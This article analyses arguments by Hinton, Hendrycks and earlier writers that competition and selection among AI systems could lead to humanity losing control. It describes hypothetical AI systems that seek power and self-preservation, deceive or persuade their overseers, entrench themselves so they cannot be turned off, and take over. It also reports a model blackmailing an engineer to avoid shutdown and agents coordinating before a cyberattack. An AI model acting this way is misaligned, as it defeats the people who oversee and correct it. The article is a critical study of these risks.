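# Competition and natural selection among AI systems as an argument for loss of control

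## What is the selection argument, and where did it come from?

The selection argument is that people could lose control of artificial intelligence through competition, even if nobody sets out to build a dangerous system. It starts from the expectation that many AI systems will compete for users, computing power and other resources. Those that do more to preserve, copy or strengthen themselves will tend to win. In time they will make up most of the systems that matter, and people will no longer be able to direct them.

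Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has made a short version of this argument in talks since leaving Google in 2023. Dan Hendrycks gave a much longer version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The idea dates from around the time Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Its vocabulary comes from biology, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether that vocabulary fits software.

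### Natural selection, breeding and training

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers spread become more common in a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three requirements, now known as Lewontin's conditions:

1. Individuals in a population vary.
2. Offspring inherit the variations.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

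While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the 1970 text perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers his own reformulations. In 1970 Lewontin required that fitness itself pass from parent to offspring. By 1985, in a version reproduced in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he required only that the variation be partly heritable, and he called the three conditions together necessary and sufficient.

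Fitness here means how fast a variant spreads relative to its rivals, not its health or merit. An AI system's fitness depends on how much people or other AI systems copy it, use it, give it computing power or build on it.

One of Lewontin's examples of selection involves molecules rather than organisms. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original under some conditions. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers and never ran short of material, after an hour at those rates there would be roughly 40,000 mutants for every molecule of the original type. Without the chemical,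 both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness depends on the environment as much as on the variant, so predicting what selection will favour among AI systems requires specifying the environment they will face.

The conditions for selection include neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin points out that selection occurs even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, if one divides faster. Competition for limited resources makes selection harsher, but it is an extra assumption.

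Hendrycks offers web browsers as an example of natural selection outside biology. Browsers differ in their features, each version keeps most of the code of the one before, and companies imitate their rivals' successes. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. So the technology spread through copying by a competitor as well as through downloads.

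People did all the choosing in that story, however, which brings it close to domestication. In domestication, or artificial selection, people choose which variants reproduce, as breeders do with dogs. This satisfies Lewontin's conditions just as well as selection in the wild does, but people determine fitness instead of the natural environment. A breeder who dislikes biting can stop breeding from dogs that bite, and a company could in principle reject harmful AI systems in the same way. The selection argument therefore needs a reason why such choices would fail. For instance, the company might lose customers to a less careful rival, or it might be unable to tell which systems are harmful.

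Training a neural network differs from both processes. A network's output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a program scores the network's output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. It repeats these steps many times on a single network, with no population or offspring. Selection can occur afterwards, when developers choose which trained networks to release, copy or use as the basis for the next, and customers choose which to pay for. Training can also instil a trait that selection would have eliminated, or remove one that selection would have favoured.

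### Selfishness and loss of control

Biologists call behaviour selfish when it helps its bearer or its copies spread at the expense of others, whatever the motive. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate sooner, so the killer leaves more offspring, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks applies the same definition to AI, and says that a system that automates a job and leaves a worker unemployed has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no intentions. This definition would also cover a spreadsheet that displaced bookkeepers.

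Self-interest, the word Hinton uses, means a system's tendency to act so as to preserve, copy or strengthen itself. A system can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without having self-interest. For example, a chatbot that users adore may spread at the expense of better products while doing nothing to protect itself. Self-interest can also stop a system from spreading, since a developer might delete a system that clumsily tried to copy itself onto other computers. Even if selection favours whatever spreads, concluding that it favours systems that look after themselves requires a further premise about which behaviour leads to spreading.

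The selection argument warns of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that shape their future. Definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as ASIS International summarises it, treats loss of control as a hypothetical risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be expensive. A summary by the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that could bring this about. These descriptions concern particular systems escaping control. The selection argument is more about a population of systems, and the loss of control it describes could happen slowly, with people still nominally in charge of each system.

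### From Butler to Moloch

The slow version of the argument is the oldest. On 13 June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, published a letter by Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". According to a note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, Henry Festing Jones reprinted the letter in 1912 and connected it with the origins of Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life whose members compete with one another for human favour. He suggests that the watch, a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, may one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler writes that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part of natural selection among machines.

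Butler expects this domestication to end with the breeders themselves domesticated. People keep improving machines because they profit from it, come to depend on them, and spend more and more of their lives tending them. Butler predicts that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Humans will lose their supremacy, but Butler supposes that the machines will treat them kindly, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. However seriously Butler meant it, the letter describes humans losing control to machines that have no greed, ambition or any other self-interest.

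More than a century later, the economist Robin Hanson moved the competition into space and modeled it mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). His colonists compete by launching "seeds" from one star, or "oasis", to another. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies act independently, that the process runs for a long time, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an unoccupied oasis, so whoever arrives first keeps it.

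Suppose that each generation of colonists advances a distance *x* in a time *T*. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. Each colony then has an average of *G* = *N*/*A* surviving seeds. At the frontier, where free oases are plentiful, the colonists who end up in front are those with the highest speed *x*/*T* that keeps *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were well above 1, some colonists could trade a little growth for a little more speed, and their descendants would pull ahead. So selection pushes speed up until each colony launches an enormous number of seeds and only about one survives on average.

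Selection therefore favours whatever keeps colonists at the leading edge, and the wish to stay behind and build a lasting civilization disappears. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns up the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had used a selection argument to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so the ones that survive to settle the galaxy are peaceful. Both arguments are Darwinian, but they differ over what causes extinction, and an appeal to selection cannot settle that by itself.

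Hanson's conclusion also depends on how much selection takes place. A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium describes a contest between "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy lives, and "Locusts", who care only about expanding. If the Locusts have only a slight advantage, much of the universe might still go to the Eudaimonians. *Space races* argues that Hanson's colonists pass through many generations because they travel short distances, whereas settlers who made long jumps would pass through few, leaving evolutionary pressure less time to work. Hanson returned to the subject in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

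The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which cites Hanson's model, centres on coordination. The competitors are mostly "uploads", human minds running on computers after a detailed brain scan. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers would soon outpace any economic growth and push average income down towards subsistence. Selection would then favour efficiency. In one scenario, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking and finally their deciding, and those who insist on doing these things themselves lose ground. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work, so play, art and friendship disappear.

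Bostrom aims to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, without predicting either outcome. "Eudaemonic" agents, those who keep consciousness and pursuits worth having for their own sake, could lose by dying out, or by surviving in undiminished numbers while their share of wealth and resources dwindles. Bostrom counts the second case as a disaster too, because of what the resources could otherwise have been used for.

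Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could prevent random mutations in software, but new variants would still arise through learning, enhancement and the recombination of modules, and some people alive now would happily make copies of themselves and give up leisure. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits selection favours, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, and selection would reappear among countries. Only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could make the policy last. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

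The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the pattern to nearly everything, including competition among companies, armies, politicians and rats. He calls the pressure on all of them Moloch, a name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In his example of a crowded island, rats that give up art to look for food leave slightly more survivors than rats that do not, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Selection favours a willingness to give up any other value for a competitive edge, but once every rival has made the same sacrifice, they have all lost the value and none has an edge.

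Alexander gives four reasons why the world is not already like that. Three are spare resources, physical limits and coordination. The fourth is that companies and politicians often win by giving people what they want. For example, a coffee grower cannot get ahead by poisoning customers, at least if they would notice. Alexander expects technology to weaken these restraints, especially once machines replace people as workers and people have little to offer as customers. The only lasting escape in the essay is a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task) that shares human values and suppresses all competition.

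Critics thought this too gloomy. Nintil, in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objected that the essay seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that relaxing the assumption even slightly, from 100% to 95% selfish, changes the prospects for niceness. A reply titled *Moloch* argued more generally that an optimisation process need not destroy everything people value. Alexander's own example of the coffee grower partly supports the critics, because competition there also serves the customer's interest. How long that remains true for AI depends on who the customers are and what they can detect.

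Bostrom and Alexander both distinguished runaway competition from the danger of a single superintelligence with badly chosen goals. Bostrom classed the single superintelligence as a sudden catastrophe and set it aside, while Alexander treated the two dangers as alternative endings. In 2023 Hinton and Hendrycks brought the two together by making the AI systems themselves the competitors. Hinton argues that if superintelligent systems compete for resources, the more self-interested ones will win and people will lose control. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and militaries will expose AI systems to natural selection, which tends to favour selfish traits over altruistic ones. According to the older argument from instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as survival, resources and power, so an AI system might seek them even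 without competitors.

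## What exactly has Hinton claimed?

Hinton has made the selection argument in lectures and interviews, usually in a few sentences. He often presents it alongside the argument from instrumental convergence, in which he calls power a "subgoal", a goal pursued as a means to another. The subgoal argument came first in his warnings, and he was still relying on it in September 2026.

### Control as a subgoal

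Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In a BBC interview that Taylor (2023) reported on 2 May, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power.

He explained the mechanism the same month at EmTech Digital, *MIT Technology Review*'s conference. According to GlobalLogic's company blog, Hinton said that people evolved with basic goals, such as eating and making copies of themselves, and that machines did not evolve and have no such goals but may develop subgoals. MIT Sloan reported that he expected an AI system to realise quickly that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with other goals. The system would not need to operate machinery itself, he argued, since something much smarter than people could manipulate them into doing it.

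In this talk, Hinton used evolution to explain why people have built-in goals and machines don't. He also said that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", meaning that biological intelligence had to evolve first and then build digital intelligence, which needs too much energy and too much careful manufacture to evolve directly. Neither remark involves machines competing with one another.

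In October 2023, at the University of Toronto, Hinton guessed that AI systems "will take over" and said he hoped he was wrong. A month later, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quoted him as saying that getting more control is "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". Hinton added that nobody knew how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control.

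Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had worked out versions of this idea years earlier. In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton acknowledged that he had been slow to see a risk others had recognised 20 years before.

### Evolution enters the argument

Hinton discussed competition among machines in the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford, on 19 February 2024. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, summarised the reasoning a week later. According to his summary, survival of the fittest takes hold when superintelligences compete. The system that can grab the most resources will be the smartest, and the need to preserve itself against rivals pushes the most intelligent system to be the most aggressive. Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, also reported Hinton's warning about superintelligences competing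 for resources. Hinton doubted that anyone could keep such systems benevolent. He thought that in competition they would "start behaving like chimpanzees", and that very smart ones with "any notion of self-preservation" might decide they were more important than people.

This mechanism differs from the one Hinton described at EmTech. The subgoal argument predicts what a single system would work out for itself, whereas the competition argument predicts which systems will survive. The competition argument could hold even if most systems saw no use in power, provided that the few that sought it outgrew the rest. Gardels's summary merges the two arguments, so that the competing systems seek control through subgoals.

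*Romanes Lecture*, a University of Oxford news report on the same event, seems to contain the opposite claim. It reports Hinton as saying that digital intelligence is immortal and does not evolve, and that this should make it less susceptible to religion and wars. If AI systems do not evolve, it is hard to see how survival of the fittest could apply to them.

The two statements are consistent if they concern different times. Engineers build today's AI systems, so the systems have not inherited the tribal aggression that evolution produced in people. Hinton had drawn the same contrast at EmTech. He warns that if superintelligences came to compete for resources, evolution would begin among them, and they could then acquire this aggression. On this reading, the danger depends on whatever starts the competition.

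Hinton calls a model immortal because people can run exactly the same model on new hardware when the old hardware fails. Many copies can also learn from different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Copies that keep merging this way stay identical, so there are no differences between them for selection to act on. Hinton's warning therefore makes more sense for separate models, such as those of rival companies, than for copies of one model.

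A month later, on 19 March, Hinton spoke at the London School of Economics (LSE, *The politics and philosophy of AI*, 2024). According to notes from the event, he said that machines could come to care about things either through subgoals or through evolution. This suggests that he sees two separate arguments, though notes are weak evidence of his exact words.

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) contains a transcript and a summary of the journalist Nicholas Thompson's interview with Hinton at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, and both can mislead. In the transcript, Hinton says that AI systems will get "a self-preservation instinct" and then corrects himself, saying "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." The summary still has him predicting "self-preservation instincts". The difference matters here because evolution produces instincts, whereas Hinton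 is describing a conclusion that a system reaches by reasoning about subgoals. The transcript also prints several of Thompson's questions under Hinton's name, and it gives the topic of an essay as "the urgency of interoperability" when the essay is about the urgency of interpretability (understanding how AI models work inside).

Remarks like these can show what Hinton claims in general terms, especially when he repeats a claim, but not whether he thinks selection among AI systems is likely or merely possible, or exactly what he means by "evolve". His probability estimates are also rough. When Thompson asked whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% in the next 20 years, Hinton answered "more or less" and called all such numbers "just gut feelings".

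### The argument in five steps

Hinton's simplest illustration uses two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested chatbot takes more computing power, becomes smarter and uses its advantage to take still more. The example usually circulates as a short quotation without a date or an occasion, so it says little about when his thinking changed. It does make the structure of the argument clear:

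1. More computing power makes an AI system smarter.
2. AI systems compete for computing power.
3. A slightly more self-interested system takes more of it.
4. The extra computing power makes that system smarter and helps it take more still, so a small difference compounds.
5. People fall too far behind to regain control.

Hinton argues for step 1. He told Thompson that people share knowledge very slowly, because a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average what they have learned. More hardware allows more copies, which can learn from more data. This is a good reason to expect extra computing power to help, but it does not show how much smarter each addition makes a system.

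Step 2 is an assumption, and it can mean two things. Companies currently own the computers and decide which systems run on them. If they give more computing power to whichever chatbot earns more, chatbots can compete for it without trying to. A self-interested chatbot then gains only if self-interest makes it more attractive to its owner or customers. Alternatively, the systems might take computing power for themselves. Self-interest would then help directly, but people would have lost some control before the competition began.

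The most important assumption, in step 3, is that at least one system already has some self-interest. Selection can make an existing trait more common, but something else has to produce the trait first. At Oxford, Hinton made the danger depend on systems getting "any notion of self-preservation", whether or not it came from competition.

Elsewhere he has suggested where it might come from. In the interview with Thompson, he thought it obvious that people would build self-preservation into battle robots. He also cited a language model that resorted to blackmail to stop an engineer from turning it off. He believed that nobody had trained the model to do this, and that it had picked up the tactic from text on the internet and used it because it could not achieve its goals if it was turned off. This last explanation is the subgoal argument again, which can fill the gap in step 3. But a system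 that has already worked out that it needs to survive and gain power is dangerous whether or not it has rivals.

Step 4 follows from the earlier steps only if extra intelligence brings in enough extra computing power for compounding to decide the winner, and if rivals cannot catch up. Hinton's example leaves both conditions open.

For step 5, Hinton relies on the observation that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He asked Lazarus, who interviewed him for *The Spectator*, to think of cases where this happens. Covid did not count, because the virus causes trouble without making decisions or being in charge. The only example Hinton knew was a baby controlling its mother. He also thinks that a system much smarter than people could talk them out of resisting. These are reasons to fear any superintelligence that wants control, even one with no competitors, because its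 power over people would come from being much smarter than they are. The contest between the chatbots explains only why the winner might want control.

### From rival systems to rival companies

In 2025 Hinton again argued from subgoals. He told Thompson that an AI agent that has to get someone from Switzerland to North America needs the subgoal of reaching an airport. He said that getting more power is an obvious subgoal for almost any task, and so is surviving long enough to finish it. A month later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Fortune, 2025). Neither account contains an argument from evolution.

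In April 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported Hinton's warning that a profit-driven arms race might be speeding up the danger. On that account, rivalry between companies affects how soon dangerous systems arrive and how carefully people prepare for them. By mid-2026, Hinton was saying that this rivalry also affects what the systems are like.

Hinton made this case at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he traced human tribalism, including loyalty to strong leaders and nastiness to other tribes, to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. He compared this with the "competitive race between companies to make the smartest possible AI", which he thought would produce beings that "aren't nice" towards people.

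In this version, companies compete with each other, and no chatbot has to grab a data centre. Developers choose what to build and the market rewards them for capability, so the process resembles domestication by breeders who care about only one trait. This avoids the weak points in steps 2 and 3, since companies plainly do compete and an AI system needs no self-interest at the start. But its conclusion is also more modest. Hinton complained that everyone was going for more intelligence while nobody put much effort into making AI systems care about people. If he is right, developers will neglect kindness, but selfish AI systems won't necessarily win.

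The comparison with chimps does not close that gap, because aggression towards outsiders could help one band defeat another, but an AI system that mistreats its users does not obviously help the company that sells it. The same history also made people loyal to their own group. A company might likewise profit from AI systems that are loyal to customers and hostile to competitors, and then it matters whom those systems treat as outsiders. Hinton's claim is most plausible for harms that customers cannot see or that fall on someone else.

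The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed a different part of the speech. In a reply that Lichtenberg quotes, Marcus wrote that researchers are creating only "interactive fiction" that imitates the language of real beings, not beings themselves. Lichtenberg comments that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. Such an error would weaken the argument from competition less, because behaviour can be selfish in the evolutionary sense whatever produces it, and a system without any inner life could still displace its rivals.

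Hinton returned to his older argument about subgoals after his move to companies. In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined asking an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in. Greater intelligence might therefore make a system safer if its main concern were human well-being, but Hinton said that the main concern of current systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

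In the same interview, Hinton conceded that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but he said it would still often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". People would then lose control to a system with no rivals and no selfish motive. Of Hinton's warnings, this is among the least similar to the one about the two chatbots.

### Hinton's remedies

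Hinton's answer to competition between companies is what he calls "intelligent design". In an early June 2026 episode announced in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said that people should design AI beings deliberately instead of leaving it to the invisible hand of economic competition. The passage comes about 38 minutes into the recording, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*. He wants AI systems to care about people "more than they care about themselves", and said that almost no resources go into finding out how to make them do so.

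At the Sana summit, Hinton was slightly more specific. He said that someone who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would build a huge computer, but someone interested in the future of humanity might try "lots and lots of bets" in the hope of developing better beings. He also recommended choosing training data with care, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Making many variants and keeping the kindest would itself be a form of selection, but people would be selecting for character instead of profit, and they would need to be able to recognise the character they wanted.

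Hinton has expressed hope that AI systems might put people first for almost as long as he has warned about them. In 2023, in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he suggested that people might manage to keep smarter systems benevolent, then added that they might not. When he discussed mothers and babies with Lazarus, he doubted that the relationship would carry over to AI. By August 2025 he was using it as a model, telling the Ai4 audience that developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct. In an interview with Zhao (2025) that December, he said he had held this view for only a few months.

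Hinton has also described a less affectionate ideal, a superintelligent executive assistant to a very dumb chief executive. In a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he described this assistant as one that had no ego and "never wanted to have more copies of itself". Such an assistant would lack the trait that drives step 3, but this would not protect it from a rival that did want copies of itself, unless people or other AI systems kept the rival in check.

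His answer to this problem is to have AI systems police other AI systems. He told Thompson that he would like international research institutes to work on making the most powerful systems benevolent, so that they could control malevolent ones trained by bad actors. But if self-interested systems gain computing power faster, as in the two-chatbots example, the benevolent systems will not stay the most powerful for long unless they have a large lead or people who prefer them keep giving them resources.

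Hinton told *The Atlantic* that independent evaluators should test AI models, and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. A government rule that kept uncaring systems off the market would change which traits competition rewards, much as Bostrom's taxes and subsidies were meant to do. Hinton does not expect companies to make this change on their own. He told *Fortune* that "short-term profits" drive the research for the companies' owners.

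The maternal model also has an evolutionary problem. Natural selection could favour mothers who cannot bear to hear their babies cry, because those babies carry their mothers' genes. People carry nothing comparable for an AI system. Caring for people could still help a system spread while people decide which systems to copy and run, but that advantage would disappear if systems began to obtain computing power for themselves.

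## How does Hendrycks's evolutionary argument work?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in March 2023. The argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken people's efforts to keep AI systems safe. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. If these systems are also more capable than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

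In one summary of the argument, Hendrycks writes that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect, but in his lecture slides he states that advanced AIs "will be selfish". The second premise has exceptions, such as ants that work for their colony, so the argument also needs a reason to think that AI will not be another exception. The conclusion depends on this reason, although Hendrycks tells readers that they may skip the part of the paper that gives it.

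### From delegation to loss of control

Hendrycks begins with an optimistic story that he considers highly improbable. A responsible company called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own. The character of most AI systems then depends on the good intentions of OpenMind's researchers.

In his less optimistic story, many companies use many different AI systems. At first the systems write emails and help with software, and employees check their work carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies see the checks as a waste of money and drop them. Their instructions also become vaguer. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign. Companies give the AI access to bank accounts, control over other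 AIs, and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out these open-ended tasks, and companies that resist such changes fall behind.

Users also set different limits on their systems. One company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on the whole. Other companies copy the successful systems, and deception and power-seeking spread with them. Some systems persuade their overseers to give them more freedom. Others become so important to power grids, finance or people's private lives that nobody wants to turn them off. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people lose their say over what the next generation is like.

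*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), a shorter version of the argument published in *Time*, describes a chief executive who keeps promoting an AI assistant until the executive's own role is "largely nominal". Each promotion makes business sense, and nobody decides to hand the economy over to AI.

Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does so. They may rationally take the risk. If both sides take it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

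The weakest step in the story is the claim that systems with fewer scruples do better. An AI that breaks the law when it can get away with it might also cheat its owner, and customers might pay extra for one that wouldn't. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) claim more narrowly that unprincipled businesses have an advantage where cheating is very profitable and hard to detect. The same claim is plausible for AI, but as with Alexander's coffee grower, much depends on what people can detect, and they can get better at detecting it.

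Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition dictates people's choices, leaving them only nominal influence over which AIs spread. Their main examples are companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too. These cases are good evidence that competition can change a company's plans, but weaker evidence about the traits of the AI systems those companies built.

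### Applying Lewontin's conditions to AI

Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets Lewontin's three conditions. Systems will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things, and because a varied group makes better decisions and is less likely to fail all at once. They will resemble their predecessors because developers reuse code, data and designs, and because AIs can imitate other AIs. Finally, some systems will spread faster than others.

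Hendrycks lists four traits that could help a system spread: being useful, only appearing useful, preserving itself and gaining power. Ordinary training can produce systems that only appear useful. People reward answers they believe are true, so a system that knows more than they do may earn more reward by repeating their mistakes than by correcting them.

Hendrycks argues that because the conditions hold, evolution by natural selection is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. That depends on how much AI systems vary, how fast they adapt and how fiercely they compete, and he expects all three to be high. He notes that computer hardware operates at least a million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up by that factor would experience each second as 11 days. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to a new human species that thinks 30% faster every year and can produce adult offspring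 for a few thousand dollars. After ten years, its members would think about 14 times as fast as at the start.

As evidence that competition is already eroding safety, Hendrycks describes the move away from programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules that people could inspect. Deep learning replaced this approach because it performed better, although its workings are much harder to understand. This shift supports the first premise, but a system that is hard to understand is not necessarily selfish.

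Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not settle that question either. Hendrycks lists musical genres, car designs and legal systems among the things that evolve, and he says that fairer legal systems tend to survive, so selection can favor fairness in some environments. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions but deny that selfishness follows.

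### Selfishness without malice or a survival instinct

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, so it does not require bad intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke does not plan this, but flukes that did it left more offspring. In the same sense, he counts a charming chatbot as selfish if its users become too attached to let anyone delete it.

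A system can also survive without a survival instinct. A company will more readily get rid of an AI it can easily turn off than one its daily operations depend on. If many companies do this, most of the remaining systems will be hard to remove, even if none of them wants to survive. This process already happens with ordinary software. For example, some banks still run decades-old programs because they are hard to replace. Those programs have not taken control of the banks, so being hard to remove is dangerous only in combination with other abilities.

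Hendrycks also distinguishes selfishness from self-preservation and power-seeking. An agent might spread its information more effectively by giving resources to its offspring, or by dying to save its relatives, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder. He often calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards people. "Selfish AIs" could therefore mean systems that fight one another, or a peaceful society of AIs that disregards people.

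### Would cooperation protect people?

Natural selection has produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with group members that have failed to feed, and in some chains of bacteria about one cell in ten dies to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that most of them would not lead AI systems to cooperate with people.

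**Kin selection.** A gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is how closely related they are. Costs and benefits are in units of fitness, such as number of offspring. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so giving up one offspring is worthwhile if it allows a sibling to have more than two extra.

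Kin selection requires the cost-benefit ratio, *c*/*b*, to be less than relatedness, *r*. Hendrycks writes that it must be greater, but this slip does not affect his conclusion. Helping people does not copy an AI's information through kinship, so *r* is close to zero and *rb* cannot exceed any substantial cost. He adds that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

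Hendrycks also claims that AIs will be nepotistic towards one another, but this is less secure. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness (*r*) depends on how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the trait that causes the helping, not on general resemblance. For two identical copies of a model, *r* is close to 1, so selection would favour helping whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Models from rival companies may be no more related in this sense than either is to us. Kin selection therefore predicts loyalty among copies, but not an alliance of all AIs against people.

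Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated before an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. But the agents all came from one developer, so this is not evidence that AIs in general would side with one another.

**Reciprocity.** Even selfish individuals may help each other if they expect the favour to be returned, or if a good reputation brings help from others. In a standard model by the biologist Martin Nowak, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the probability that the same two individuals will meet again, *c* is what the helper gives up, and *b* is what the recipient gains. Hendrycks argues that *b* will shrink as AIs become more capable, because people will have less to offer them. He points out that people rarely cooperate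 with ravens. If *b* falls below *c*, direct reciprocity can't sustain cooperation even when the two are certain to meet again. In his slides, he also expects trade to become less useful to AIs as they advance.

However, what people can offer depends on what they own as well as how intelligent they are. A landlord can collect rent from a much more intelligent tenant. As long as people own the data centres and decide which models run in them, they have something every AI needs. Economists would add that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But trade helps people only if dealing with them is worth the delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that involving people would slow AIs down.

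**Group selection.** Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks argues that group selection would protect people only if a group of people and AIs did better than the AIs would alone. Otherwise, the AIs would gain by leaving. Like Hinton, he points to chimpanzees' hostility towards other groups, and he warns that group selection could make AIs kinder to each other and more hostile to people.

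At present, though, the competing groups are mostly companies, which contain both people and AIs and belong to people. As in Hinton's example, an AI could take the computers for itself only if people had already lost some control. Like the objection to reciprocity, this argument explains why powerful AIs might not return control to people better than it explains how they would get it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They expect people to select cooperative AIs at first, but expect this to stop working once AIs run most processes and deal mainly with one another.

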